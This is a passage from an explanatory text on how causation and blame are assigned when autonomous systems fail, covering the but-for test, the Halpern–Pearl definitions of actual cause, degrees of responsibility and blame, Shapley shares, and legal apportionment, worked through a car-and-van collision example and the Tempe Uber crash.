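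*Learning from the Failure of Autonomous and Intelligent Systems* (Macrae, 2021) also reanalyses the Tempe crash as a failure of a whole system, but it sorts the sources of risk into five domains, including structural and organisational ones, instead of levels of control. A prevention team can use the lists of causes from both analyses, since an extra recommendation does little harm, but a defendant who appears on only one list has more reason to object.

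## What counts as a cause when several things fail?

Under the but-for test, a factor counts as a cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The test works well when one thing goes wrong, but when several do, the result can depend on details unrelated to how well any part performed.

In the example of the car and the van, the pedestrian came into view at 28 m, and under the but-for test only the van counts as a cause, not the late reaction or the weak brakes. Suppose the van had stood in a slightly different place and she had come into view at 32 m. With both faults, the car needs 37.5 m to stop and still hits her, but with either fault corrected it would have stopped 2 m short of her. The late reaction, the weak brakes and the van are now all but-for causes, although the model and the brakes performed the same as before.

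The test also gives the same answer in cases that are clearly different. A car without faults needs 22.5 m to stop. If the pedestrian had come into view at 20 m, even that car would have hit her, so the faults would not have affected whether there was a collision. At 28 m they did, because a car with neither fault would have stopped. Yet the van is the only but-for cause in both cases.

The collision at 28 m is a case of overdetermination, in which two faults are each enough to cause the outcome, so removing only one would not have prevented it. The but-for test also has a problem with preemption, in which one cause acts before a backup can. Suppose a car fails to brake and hits a pedestrian. If it had stopped, she would have walked into the next lane, where a second driver, looking at a phone, would have hit her. She would have been injured either way, so under the test the first car's failure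 to brake did not cause her injury. Philosophers usually discuss preemption using two children, Suzy and Billy, who both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have done so a moment later.

### Structural equations

The best-known attempt to repair the test starts with structural equations, which are formulas stating how each variable in a causal model depends on the others. For the car and the van, they could be:

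reaction time = 1.0 s if the model is slow, otherwise 0.5 s

deceleration = 5 m/s² if the brakes are weak, otherwise 7.5 m/s²

sight distance = 28 m if the van is there, otherwise 40 m

stopping distance = 15 × reaction time + 15² / (2 × deceleration)

collision = yes if the stopping distance is greater than the sight distance, otherwise no

The equals sign works in one direction only, like an instruction in a computer program. Better brakes shorten the stopping distance, but an uphill road that shortens it does not improve the brakes. To find out what would have happened without a fault, an analyst replaces one formula with a fixed value and recalculates the others. For example, setting the reaction time to 0.5 seconds reduces the stopping distance to 30 m, but the last line still gives a collision.

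The analyst takes some facts as given, in this case the car's speed of 15 m/s and the dry road. Because the equations have no variables for these facts, the analyst cannot use them to identify either fact as a cause, however much it mattered. This excludes the car's speed, even though at 12 m/s the car would have stopped in time despite both faults.

### The Halpern–Pearl definition

The computer scientists Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl published a definition of actual cause, meaning a cause of one particular past event, in 2001 and revised it in 2005. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, made it simpler and stricter. In this modified version, a candidate has to meet three conditions:

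1. The candidate and the harm both happened.
2. Changing the candidate would have prevented the harm, possibly with some other variables held at the values they actually had.
3. No smaller part of the candidate meets the first two conditions.

Most of the work is in the second condition, which Halpern writes as

(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ

Here M is the causal model and u stands for the background facts. X is the candidate cause and x′ is the value it changes to. W is the set of variables held fixed at their actual values, w. φ is the harm, and ¬ means "not". If W is empty, this is the but-for test.

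At 28 m, the late reaction alone fails the second condition. The car would still need 30 m to stop if the model reacted on time, and holding other variables at their actual values does not change this, because the brakes were actually weak. The weak brakes alone fail for the same reason. Correcting both faults cuts the stopping distance to 22.5 m and prevents the collision. The pair also meets the third condition, because correcting only one fault would not prevent it. The late reaction and the weak brakes are therefore a cause together, and each is part of a cause, while the van is a cause by itself.

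| Pedestrian visible at | But-for causes | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | The van | The van |
| 28 m | The van | The van; the two faults together |
| 32 m | The van; the late reaction; the weak brakes | The van; the late reaction; the weak brakes |

The modified definition distinguishes the case at 20 m from the case at 28 m, which the but-for test could not do. Its causes also differ from the minimal cut sets of a fault tree. A minimal cut set, such as the hidden pedestrian together with the late reaction, is enough to produce the collision, whereas changing a cause in Halpern's sense is enough to prevent it.

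The definition handles preemption by letting the analyst hold variables fixed. In the two-car case, the second car did not hit the pedestrian. If the analyst holds that fact fixed and makes the first car stop, the pedestrian is unharmed, so the first car's failure to brake is a cause. The second driver's inattention is not a cause, because changing it makes no difference, no matter what the analyst holds fixed. This works only if the causal model has a separate variable for whether each car hit the pedestrian. Without those variables, the equations look the same as in overdetermination, and the definition treats the two drivers alike.

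### How the earlier versions differ

The 2001 and 2005 versions let the analyst set other variables to values they did not have. At 28 m, the analyst may imagine that the brakes were sound. The late reaction then decides whether the car stops, so it counts as a cause by itself. By the same argument, so do the weak brakes. A further condition limits what the analyst may imagine. The 2005 revision tightened this condition because the first version gave odd results. For example, if a man loaded a gun that nobody fired and a prisoner was shot dead with another gun, the first version counted the loader as a cause of the death.

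Halpern compares the versions using an example in which company A dumps 100 kg of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60 kg, and the fish die.

| Amount needed to kill the fish | Modified definition | Earlier versions |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | A and B are each a cause | A and B are each a cause |
| 80 kg | Only A is a cause | A is a cause; B may be |
| 50 kg | A and B are a cause together | A and B are each a cause |

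In the middle row, the earlier versions count B as a cause only if A could have dumped an amount between 21 and 79 kg. It seems strange for B's status to depend on something A could have done but did not. But clearing B completely is also uncomfortable, and Halpern notes that the law typically treats B as a contributing cause.

All three versions agree about but-for causes, and anything that is part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both earlier ones. The earlier versions are close to the legal scholar Richard Wright's test, in which a cause is a necessary element of a set of conditions that was sufficient for the harm. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (Halpern, 2008) gives conditions under which a version of Wright's test matches the Halpern–Pearl definition, and all of Halpern and Pearl's examples meet those conditions.

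The modified definition helps an investigator distinguish cases where both faults were needed from cases where either fault was enough. But "part of a cause" is an unfamiliar idea, and a defendant may take it as an acquittal. Halpern writes that there is no convincing way to prove any definition right, and that the best anyone can do is show that it is useful.

### Why the van looks less like a cause

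Most people would find it odd to name a parked van as the only cause of a collision in which the car reacted late and had weak brakes. Halpern and the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock explain this by what is normal. A fire needs oxygen, but people call oxygen a cause only if it was not supposed to be there. In *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling* (2011), they describe someone who usually leaves work at 5:30 and gets home at 6:00, but one day arrives at 6:10 because of unusually heavy traffic. Leaving at 5:20 would also have prevented the delay, but people blame the traffic.

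To capture this, they amend the definition to count an imagined alternative only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. For the two faults, the alternative is a car that reacts on time and has sound brakes, which is more normal than the real one. For the van, the alternative is an empty space at the kerb. Where parked vehicles are usual, that may be less normal than a van, in which case the van is not a cause.

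A milder version ranks causes instead of excluding them. *Graded Causation and Defaults* (2013) develops the theory, and *Compact Representations of Extended Causal Models* (2013) applies it to a story about pens. A professor and an assistant each take a pen from a desk, leaving none, though only the assistant is allowed to take them. Both acts are but-for causes of the shortage, but the professor's ranks higher because a situation in which only the assistant takes a pen is more normal than one in which only the professor does. On this approach, the van remains a cause but ranks below the two faults.

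The rule also explains why most people would blame the braking threshold, not the red truck, for the simulated car's stop in the roundabout.

However, "normal" can mean usual, legal, customary or morally right, and Halpern and Hitchcock accept that all of these affect how people judge causes. These meanings often conflict. Double-parking outside a school may be both common and illegal, so a double-parked vehicle that hides a child is normal in one sense and abnormal in another. A learned controller raises the same difficulty. If every car of this type takes 1.0 second to react, a slow reaction is usual for it and abnormal only against a standard someone has set. Applying the rule therefore requires deciding what counts as a defect, a question the definition of cause was supposed to leave aside. BSPS's *Actual Causality*, a review of Halpern's book from the British Society for the Philosophy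 of Science, also argues that the discussion of normality compromises the basic idea.

### Three diagrams of Tempe

In *Designing Accountable Systems*, Kacianka and Pretschner build causal models of the Tempe crash with yes-or-no variables for Uber, its software, Volvo, Volvo's emergency braking, the safety driver, the car's path and the collision. They draw three diagrams of how the car could be controlled. The driver can change the car's path directly in one, acts through Uber's software in another, and has no influence in the third.

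Kacianka and Pretschner's verdict on the driver, who did not act in time to stop the car hitting the pedestrian, depends on how the diagram connects the driver to the car's path. If the driver can change the path directly, acting would have prevented the collision, so the driver is a cause. If the driver has no influence, acting would have changed nothing, so the driver is not a cause and, on their account, cannot be accountable. If the driver's input passes through the software, the driver is a cause when a request to brake always takes effect, but may not be when the software can overrule it.

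This dependence matters little here, because anyone can check which diagram matches the car. The operator in Tempe could brake or steer at any moment, so the diagram with direct control is correct and she was a cause. But no diagram has an arrow from Uber to the operator, although Uber's weak supervision plausibly affected how closely she watched the road. With that arrow, Uber could also be a cause through her.

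The treatment of Volvo is less convincing. One variable covers both whether Uber's software avoids the pedestrian and whether Uber has disabled Volvo's braking. If the variable is on, the software changes the car's path and there is no collision. If it is off, Volvo's braking depends only on Volvo. In fact, Uber had disabled the braking and its software still failed to avoid the pedestrian, but neither setting represents this. To reproduce the collision, the researchers also switch Volvo's variable off, so Volvo passes the but-for test.

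Giving Uber's two actions separate variables corrects this. Volvo had supplied the braking and Uber had disabled it, so Volvo's conduct is not a cause. Disabling the braking is a cause, assuming the braking would have worked. Kacianka and Pretschner call their example highly simplified, and such simplifications can easily change which company's conduct counts as a cause.

### Searching a controller's behaviour

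The Tempe diagrams treat the driving software as a single box. Lu, Ruchkin and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Repair of Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems*, try to identify which part of a learned controller's behaviour caused a failure. They examine only which command the controller gives in each situation, not the network's internal weights.

The test problem was mountain car, a standard task in which a simulated car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the hill on its right in under 110 time steps. Its motor is too weak to climb directly, so it first has to back up the hill on its left to gain speed. A neural network trained for the task failed to get the car there in time.

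The researchers divided the possible positions and speeds into 252 cells and the commands into 20 levels, which turned the network into a table with one command for each cell. They tried random tables until one got the car up the hill. Then they changed its entries back towards the network's own, one step at a time, and kept each change that still let the car succeed. In the case they describe in detail, 153 of the 252 entries still differed from the network's at the end. They identified the network's commands in those cells as the actual cause of the failure. The car reached the top with the repaired table, and with two others found in the same way.

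The method is better at producing a repair than at showing what was wrong. A list of 153 cells out of 252 is not a very informative diagnosis, and it seems longer than the definition allows. A successful run takes fewer than 110 steps and uses one cell per step, so at least 43 of the listed cells cannot have affected it, and a smaller set would have been enough. The list can also change with the random starting table.

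Lu and colleagues suggest that if the search finds no repair, the cause lies elsewhere, such as in the environment, another component, or a combination of components. After 3,838 failures in a row, they can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 0.1% of the possible tables would work. But there are 20²⁵² possible tables, so more than 10³⁰⁰ of them could still work. Good controllers are rare among random ones, so a failed search is weak evidence that the controller was not at fault.

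A successful search can mislead in the opposite direction. In the 28 m example, a search that allows reaction times as short as 0.36 seconds will identify the model as a cause, even though a model that met the developer's 0.5-second target would still have hit the pedestrian.

### Which obstacles were enough?

Elimelech, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Actual Causality*, kept the controller fixed and changed the environment. In their simulation, a neural network steered a car along a track, using a laser scanner to detect round obstacles. For each of 32 crashes, they looked for the smallest set of obstacles that would make the car crash in the same way without the others.

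They had to adapt the definition for this. Obstacles that the car never detected cannot be part of the explanation, since they could not have affected its steering. The crash also has to be of the same type, which here means hitting the same obstacle. In one example, the car still crashes after they remove an obstacle, but somewhere else, so the remaining obstacles do not explain the original crash.

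The simplest method tests every combination of the obstacles the car detected. A faster one removes random groups of obstacles and scores each obstacle by its degree of responsibility. An obstacle scores higher if removing it along with only a few others prevents the crash. The method then restores obstacles in order of score until the same crash happens again, and removes any that aren't needed to reproduce it.

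| Obstacles on the track | Median size of the smallest set | Median runs, every combination | Median runs, faster method with 200 random trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 64 | 237 |
| 9 | 2.5 | 192 | 342 |
| 12 | 3 | 1,024 | 335 |
| 15 | 3 | 1,152 | 399 |

In these tests, the faster method matched the smallest sets. It saved most of the work on crowded tracks but was slower when there were few obstacles. Without the final step, which drops obstacles, it needed only about 207 runs on the crowded tracks, but the median set grew to seven or more obstacles.

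Reducing a crash among 15 obstacles to the three that matter helps an engineer build similar scenes and test the next version of the network on them. But the attribution is one-sided, because the researchers vary only the obstacles and hold the controller fixed. Their explanation can never include the controller, even though the controller's task was to avoid obstacles wherever they stood. In the case of the car and the van, the method could identify the van and the pedestrian as causes, but not the late reaction or the weak brakes.

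Elimelech and colleagues also look for sets that are enough to produce a crash, so their explanations are closer to minimal cut sets than to Halpern's causes. They plan to look next for the smallest sets whose removal prevents the crash. The controller still couldn't appear in those sets unless they also gave it a variable.

### Whoever picks the variables picks the culprit

Lu and colleagues could blame only the controller, and Elimelech and colleagues only the obstacles, because those were the things they had chosen to vary. Critics can object to the definition as a whole on the same grounds, because if the verdict depends on the variables, whoever chooses them also determines what gets blamed.

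Adding a variable to a causal model can also change which failures count as causes. Suppose the brake manufacturer's lawyer accepts every fact about the collision at 28 m but adds a variable for a collision that weak brakes bring about without a late reaction. Its actual value is "no" because the reaction was late. If the lawyer holds it at "no" and corrects the reaction, the collision disappears. The late reaction is now a cause by itself, and the weak brakes are not part of any cause. The model developer's lawyer can get the opposite result by adding a variable for a collision that a late reaction brings about without weak brakes.

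| Variables in the causal model | Causes, apart from the van |
|---|---|
| Late reaction, weak brakes, van | The two faults together |
| The same, plus a collision from weak brakes alone | The late reaction |
| The same, plus a collision from a late reaction alone | The weak brakes |
| The same, plus a separate variable for each of the three possible impact speeds | The late reaction; the weak brakes |

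All four causal models make the same prediction, crash or no crash, for every combination of faults, so no crash test can show which one is right.

Halpern noticed this pattern in the example of a forest fire that either a lightning strike or a dropped match would have started on its own, and he regards it as a strength. On this view, adding a variable shows which aspect of the event we care about. The view is reasonable for the last row. Someone who cares how fast the car was going when it hit the pedestrian should treat each fault as a cause, because each made the impact worse. The view is harder to defend for the two middle rows, where each lawyer has added only the variable that helps one side.

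Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, replies more generally that something is a cause only relative to a particular causal model, so the argument should be about which model better represents the world. People already argue about this in court, usually without stating their assumptions. Halpern and Hitchcock add that once the variables are chosen, the equations between them are objective and testable. In their example of a traffic accident, an engineer points to the road design, an educator to poor driver training, a sociologist to a nearby pub and a psychologist to the driver's recent breakup. All four can be right, and a lawyer who blames the brakes has to justify using a model that focuses on them.

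The reply works well when the dispute is about facts. In Tempe, for example, evidence can establish whether the operator was able to override the software. Evidence cannot settle the dispute between the two lawyers, because both sides' claims are true. The brake manufacturer can point out that the car had 13 m left when the brakes came on and sound brakes would have needed 15 m, so the late reaction had already made the collision unavoidable. The developer can answer that the brakes were weak before the pedestrian appeared, so even a prompt reaction could not have saved her. The fairest solution is probably to treat the two faults alike, by adding both variables or neither, and to choose the variables before anyone works out whom they favour.

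Halpern (2014), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, also showed that under the 2005 version of the definition, repeatedly adding variables can make the answer to "is this a cause?" alternate endlessly between yes and no, even though each new causal model preserves all the relations in the one before. Taking normality into account prevents this, provided that it would be abnormal for the new variables to depart from their equations. Adding variables then cannot turn a single factor that is not a cause into one.

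That result offers some protection to people who have been cleared, but Halpern calls the assumption behind it a strong one. The result also does not prevent an added variable from turning a cause into a non-cause. Under the 2005 version, the weak brakes start out as a cause, and the manufacturer can still clear them by adding its extra variable. Halpern concedes that the choice of variables is a powerful tool that "can be abused", and recommends including variables that describe how the harm came about.

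### How hard is the computation?

With three possible causes, an investigator can check every combination by hand. But the second condition allows any set of other variables to be held fixed, so each additional variable doubles the number of sets to check. With 20 such variables, there are about a million sets.

Halpern proved that checking whether a single factor is a cause under the modified definition is NP-complete. A proposed answer is therefore quick to verify, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Checking a combination of factors is somewhat harder because it also requires ruling out every smaller combination. Checking causes under the earlier versions of the definition is harder still.

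Lu and colleagues' random sampling and Elimelech and colleagues' responsibility scores both avoid checking everything. Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour (2024), in *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement*, use a more formal method based on a program that works out whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. They give the program two simplified versions of the system's recorded behaviour. The first leaves out some possible behaviour, and the program searches it for one run in which the suspected cause and the failure both happen and another in which neither does. The second includes some behaviour that the system could not produce, and the program uses it to check that the suspected cause leads to the failure in all comparable runs. If either step fails, the method adds detail and tries again.

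The method was tested on a neural network for the mountain car problem, a learned controller for a simulated lunar lander and a conventional autopilot for a simulated F-16. In each case, it searched for the earliest bad decision that led to the failure. It was several orders of magnitude faster than running the same program on the full data. Any cause it reports meets the definition, but it can miss causes, so the controller may still be at fault even if the method finds none.

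## Can blame be divided into percentages?

Halpern's definition identifies causes, but an insurer splitting a bill between two companies also needs to know how much each cause counts. Researchers have proposed several methods for calculating this, and these methods give different answers for the car, the van and the pedestrian.

### Degree of responsibility

Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, score each factor by how close it came to deciding the outcome:

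degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)

A cause scores 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before that cause made the difference by itself. A factor that is not a cause scores 0. If a candidate wins an election by 6 votes to 5, each of the six people who voted for the winner scores 1, because any one of them could have reversed the result. If the candidate wins 11–0, five other people would have to switch sides before a single vote mattered, so each voter scores 1/6.

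When the pedestrian comes into view at 28 m, the van scores 1 because the car would have stopped in time if the van had not been there. The late reaction and the weak brakes each score 1/2, because correcting one would have prevented the collision only if the other were also corrected. At 32 m, removing the van or correcting either fault would have been enough to prevent the collision, so all three score 1.

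The scores add up to 2 in the first case and 3 in the second. They don't have to add up to 1, because several factors can be decisive at once, as the six voters were. The insurer could divide each score by the total, which at 28 m would give the van 50% and each fault 25%. But those percentages would shrink if someone added another factor, such as the pedestrian's decision to cross.

The score can also depend on which imagined events the investigator allows. Suppose Suzy's rock broke the bottle just before Billy's would have. She scores 1 if the investigator allows the possibility that Billy throws and misses, but 1/2 if the investigator rules that out because his aim was perfect.

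Chockler and Halpern accept that "degree of criticality" might have been a better name for their measure, which ignores the size of each contribution. In one case, one person dumps 900 pounds of garbage on a porch and another dumps 100. The porch can bear only 999 pounds, so it collapses. They give each person 1/2, but under their own definition each scores 1, because removing either load would have kept the porch standing. They suggest weighting the factors by size. That would give 0.9 and 0.1 if either load alone could have broken the porch, but in their case the weights cancel out and both people still score 1.

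The measure works better for engineers who want to know how robust a system is. If a component's degree of responsibility for keeping the system running is 1, the system stops when that component fails. If no component scores more than 1/3, the system can survive two failures at once.

### Degree of blame

An investigator needs to know all the relevant facts to calculate a degree of responsibility. For uncertain cases, Chockler and Halpern define the degree of blame as the average degree of responsibility across the situations a person considers possible, weighted by each situation's probability. Suppose ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, and only one has a live bullet, but none of them knows which one. The marksman with the live bullet has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

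Suppose nobody can tell whether the pedestrian came into view at 28 m or 32 m, and the two distances are equally likely. Each fault then gets 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, and the van gets 1.

Those figures are based on what an investigator knows after the collision. Chockler and Halpern's definition uses what a person believed before acting, which can greatly change the result. Before releasing the software, the developer would have had to consider every encounter with a pedestrian, including the harmless ones, which score 0. In the fault tree example, something hid the pedestrian in 1 encounter in 100, and nearly all cars had sound brakes. With sound brakes, the slow model causes a collision at 28 m but not at 32 m. Its degree of blame before release is therefore about 0.01 × 0.5, or 0.005.

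A court may also ask what someone should have known. Chockler and Halpern describe a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. The doctor's degree of blame for the patient's death is 0 when judged by the doctor's actual beliefs, but high when judged by what the doctor would have known after reading the literature and checking the patient's blood pressure. A developer who never tested the model on half-hidden pedestrians is in much the same position.

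They also show how the average could be converted into a sum of money. In their example, a farmer's spraying raises a neighbour's chance of catching a cold from 20% to 30%, and a cold costs $300. Before anyone is ill, the expected cost of the spraying is $30. Once the neighbour has a cold, the chance that the spraying made the difference is one in three, so the farmer's degree of blame is 1/3 and the damage attributed to the farmer is $100. This calculation relies on the monotonicity assumption from the replays, which here means that spraying never prevents a cold.

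### Shapley shares

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a method for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, and others have since used it to divide harm. The method starts with no factors present and adds them one at a time. In each order, the factor that turns a safe stop into a collision is assigned all the harm. A factor's Shapley value is its average share over all possible orders.

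| Order of adding the factors | Decisive factor at 28 m | Decisive factor at 32 m |
|---|---|---|
| Van, late reaction, weak brakes | Late reaction | Weak brakes |
| Van, weak brakes, late reaction | Weak brakes | Late reaction |
| Late reaction, van, weak brakes | Van | Weak brakes |
| Weak brakes, van, late reaction | Van | Late reaction |
| Late reaction, weak brakes, van | Van | Van |
| Weak brakes, late reaction, van | Van | Van |

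At 28 m, the van is decisive in four of the six orders and each fault in one, so the shares are 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6. At 32 m, the collision requires all three factors, so whichever comes last is decisive and each gets 1/3. In general, for n factors,

share of factor i = sum over all groups S without i of [s! × (n − s − 1)! / n!] × [harm with S and i − harm with S alone]

where s is the number of factors in S. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orders in which exactly the factors in S come before i.

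The main argument for the method is that no other satisfies three simple rules, or axioms. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply this result to teams of decision-makers:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole harm.
- Symmetry: factors that make the same difference get the same share.
- Contribution monotonicity: a factor's share depends only on the differences it makes, and never falls when they grow.

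Symmetry is the doubtful assumption when dividing blame. At 32 m, it gives a legally parked van the same share as brakes that someone failed to maintain. This is reasonable if the shares measure only the difference each factor made, but blame also depends on who neglected a duty.

In *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value* (2016), Ferey and Dehez apply the method to law and allow for this by giving the factors different weights. The Restatement (Third) of Torts, an influential summary of American injury law, divides a loss first by causation and then by responsibility, and they show that a weighted Shapley value matches these two steps. But someone still has to choose the weights, and at 32 m the shares are simply proportional to them. If a judge gives the van a weight of 1 and each fault a weight of 2, the shares are 20%, 40% and 40%.

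*How to Share Joint Liability* (Dehez and Ferey, 2024) calls a judgment acceptable if no group of defendants can object to it. It proves that weighted Shapley values always produce acceptable judgments and that every acceptable judgment corresponds to some set of weights. The method can therefore identify the weights implied by a judge's decision, but it can't show that those weights are right.

The shares also depend on how the analyst groups the factors. If one company made both the model and the brakes, the analyst might treat the car as a single factor. The car and the van then get half each at both distances. This grouping raises the company's share from 1/3 to 1/2 at 28 m and lowers it from 2/3 to 1/2 at 32 m.

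### Distance-weighted responsibility

None of these methods considers how large a change would have prevented the harm. Yaacov, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Analysis of Failures of Cyber-Physical Systems with Continuous Inputs*, add this:

distance-weighted responsibility = 1 / (1 + d)

Here d is the distance from the actual event to the nearest alternative in which the failure does not happen and the factor is among the things changed. A factor scores close to 1 if a tiny change that includes it would have prevented the failure.

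The method extends the work of Elimelech and colleagues, who explained simulated crashes by removing obstacles from a track. Removing any one of five obstacles prevented one of the crashes, so all five had a degree of responsibility of 1. When Yaacov and colleagues moved the obstacles instead, the scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.90. The three obstacles that were enough to reproduce the crash without the others had the highest scores.

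The researchers estimate the scores by shifting randomly chosen obstacles by random amounts and looking for the smallest shifts that change the outcome. As in the earlier work, they then use the scores to search for an explanation, meaning a small set of obstacles that reproduces the crash. They tested this on 1,500 crashes in two driving simulators, with neural networks steering the cars past 10 to 14 obstacles on 15 types of track. The new scores consistently led to an explanation in fewer simulator runs than the old scores.

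Many crashes had more than one explanation, so the researchers also measured how early in each ranking the complete explanations appeared. On a scale from 0 to 1, the new scores achieved 0.19 to 0.46 and the old ones 0.08 to 0.41. The new scores did better in 74 of the 75 combinations of track and number of obstacles, and tied in the other. This is good evidence that distance helps an engineer search for an explanation, but the researchers did not test whether the scores would be fair shares of blame.

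In those tests, every distance was between positions on a track, but in the example of the car and the van, an investigator would have to compare metres with seconds. The table shows the scores at 28 m if the investigator changes one factor at a time. In the last column, each change is a fraction of the full correction, which is 0.5 seconds for the reaction, 2.5 m/s² for the brakes and 12 m for the van.

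| Factor | Change needed to avoid the collision | Score using seconds | Score using milliseconds | Score using fractions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late reaction | 0.63 s faster | 0.61 | 0.002 | 0.44 |
| Weak brakes | 3.7 m/s² stronger | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.41 |
| Van | 9.5 m more visibility | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.56 |

The factor that ranks first changes with the choice of units. Yaacov and colleagues let the user choose the distance measure, which is reasonable for a search tool but would give the parties to a lawsuit another point to dispute.

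The definition also allows several factors to change at once. On the scale in the last column, using straight-line distance, the smallest change that avoids the collision improves all three factors a little. Because all three are part of that change, they all score about 0.64, and none ranks above the others.

### Several decision-makers

A driving model, a safety driver and a remote assistant may each make many decisions during one trip, and each responds to what the others do. Triantafyllou and colleagues studied how to divide the blame when a team does worse than it could have. The simplest method sets each member's blame equal to the improvement that member could have made alone, a numerical version of the but-for test.

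They tried this on four simulated agents that all kept making the wrong choice. When success required only one agent to change, the method assigned more total blame than the team's loss. When it required two, the method assigned none, just as the but-for test blames neither fault at 28 m. The Shapley values added up to exactly the team's loss each time.

But the Shapley value can assign more blame for better work. In another simulation, one agent steered across a grid and a second could override it, with a penalty for doing so. The second agent did best when it had an accurate picture of the first one's mistakes, but its share of the blame was not lowest then. This can happen because the Shapley value is also based on what would have happened if the first agent had performed as well as possible, in which case frequent overrides are a waste. A safety driver who often brakes because the software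 is unreliable could be at a disadvantage for the same reason.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no method can always avoid this problem while also dividing the whole loss, treating equal contributors equally and clearing those who contributed nothing. They conclude that no single method is best.

Investigators often have only an estimate of how each agent in a team behaves. In the simulations, Shapley shares based on such an estimate typically assigned an agent too much blame, and the excess grew with the uncertainty. A more cautious version never assigned any agent too much blame, but it left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

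*Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2022) identifies a flaw in the degree of responsibility as well. If an assassin poisons a victim's water and would have poisoned it later had the first attempt not taken place, preventing the death requires two changes, so the assassin scores 1/2. An assassin with no backup plan scores 1. By the same logic, a driving model that missed a pedestrian and would have missed her again a moment later scores lower than one that would have recovered. The paper's own measure doesn't count an agent's backup plans in its favour, so both assassins score 1.

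Researchers compared several measures of responsibility on 250 simulated card games in which two teammates played against two opponents. In one five-card game that ended in a draw, they found 19 different sets of changes that would have given the team a win. As the measures took more of this information into account, most of the responsibility moved from one teammate to the other. Correcting what the researchers regard as errors in the standard definitions of cause also changed the teammates' scores, by a combined 0.5 to 1.12 in the most affected games, depending on the measure. Each player's maximum score is 1.

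*Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) examines a simulation in which an AI recommends treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician accepts or overrides them. In one case where treatment failed, the researchers estimate that overriding one recommendation would have given an 82% chance of success. About 54% of that effect would have come through the patient's condition, and the rest through the later actions of the clinician and the AI. The researchers used the Shapley value to divide this remaining share between the two. They suggest that a clinician who could not have predicted the AI's later recommendations should bear 73.5% of the blame for accepting the earlier one, not all of it.

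The researchers then examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have saved a treatment. The sum of the separate effects through the clinician and the AI differed from the joint effect by up to 95%, so they needed the Shapley value. The clinician's share shrank as their trust in the AI grew, and it reached zero when they accepted every recommendation. These shares sensibly describe whose decisions carried the effect, but treating them as blame would excuse clinicians for never checking the AI, much like accepting the Tempe operator's phone use as a defence.

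### Moving the van by four metres

Supporters of dividing blame into percentages point out that payments have to be divided somehow. Ferey and Dehez argue that courts do not always follow clear and consistent principles when several people have caused a loss, and that explicit axioms would help. *Causation and the Incentives of Multiple Injurers* also prefers the Shapley value to Wright's test, partly because of its axioms. It finds that both methods give people the right incentives to take care, because both fully compensate the victim.

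Others deny that there is anything for the shares to measure. Sartorio's *Causation Doesn't Come in Degrees* challenges philosophers who hold that civilians are not legitimate targets in war because they contribute so little to it. Kaiserman's *Causal Contribution* (2016) takes a middle position, that something either is a cause or is not, but causes can contribute to different extents.

Philosophers test these views on two cases in which a pair of assassins shoot someone at the same moment. In the first case, either bullet would have been enough to kill, and in the second it took both. The second pair scores higher if we measure how necessary each shot was, and the first if we measure how close each shot came to being sufficient. Yet few people would say that either pair is less guilty than the other.

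The two faults raise the same puzzle, because either one alone was enough to cause the collision at 28 m, while both were needed at 32 m. The table adds two versions of the Shapley value that divide the severity of the impact instead of treating the collision as all or nothing.

| Measure | Van, late reaction, weak brakes at 28 m | Van, late reaction, weak brakes at 32 m |
|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1, 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1, 1 |
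| Shapley share of the collision | 67%, 17%, 17% | 33% each |
| Shapley share of the impact speed | 50%, 27%, 22% | 33% each |
| Shapley share of the impact energy | 42%, 32%, 26% | 33% each |

The model and the brakes performed identically at both distances, but the brakes' share of the collision doubled because the van was in a different place. Supporters of shares can reply that contributions depend on circumstances, just as a vote matters more in a close election. That is a fair reply, but it means that a share cannot measure how badly a company built its product. The size of the change also depends partly on the method. Shares of the collision jump at 30 m, where one fault alone stops being enough to cause it, while shares of speed or energy change gradually. Sartorio's side has the stronger argument, since the facts of the collision do not determine which row to use.

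But the court still has to divide the payment, and the choice of row matters much less for that. Suppose the van was legally parked and only the two companies are liable. Dividing the collision between them gives each company half at both distances. Dividing the speed or the energy gives the model's developer about 55% at 28 m and half at 32 m. The four-metre difference mainly changes the van's share, which nobody has to pay. If one company had ignored warnings about its product, a court or jury would have good reason to depart from an equal split, but that reason would come from the company's conduct, not from these calculations.

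## How does the law assign responsibility?

The legal rule a court applies when dividing a loss determines which evidence matters. Courts judge negligence by how people behaved and product liability by how the machine performed. If several parties are responsible, juries in most US states assign each a percentage of the fault.

### Conduct, defects and percentages

In a negligence claim, the court compares the defendant's conduct with what a reasonable person or company would have done in the same position. If the pedestrian in the example sued a fleet manager who had ignored warnings about the brakes, her lawyer would start with the service records. If she sued the model's developer, her lawyer would look for evidence of how the company had tested a model that took 1.0 second to react, and why the company released it. A replay with a reference driver is less useful here because it measures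 the car's driving, not the developer's decisions. But the developer would find the release hard to defend if it had run such a replay beforehand and seen its car do worse than a careful human.

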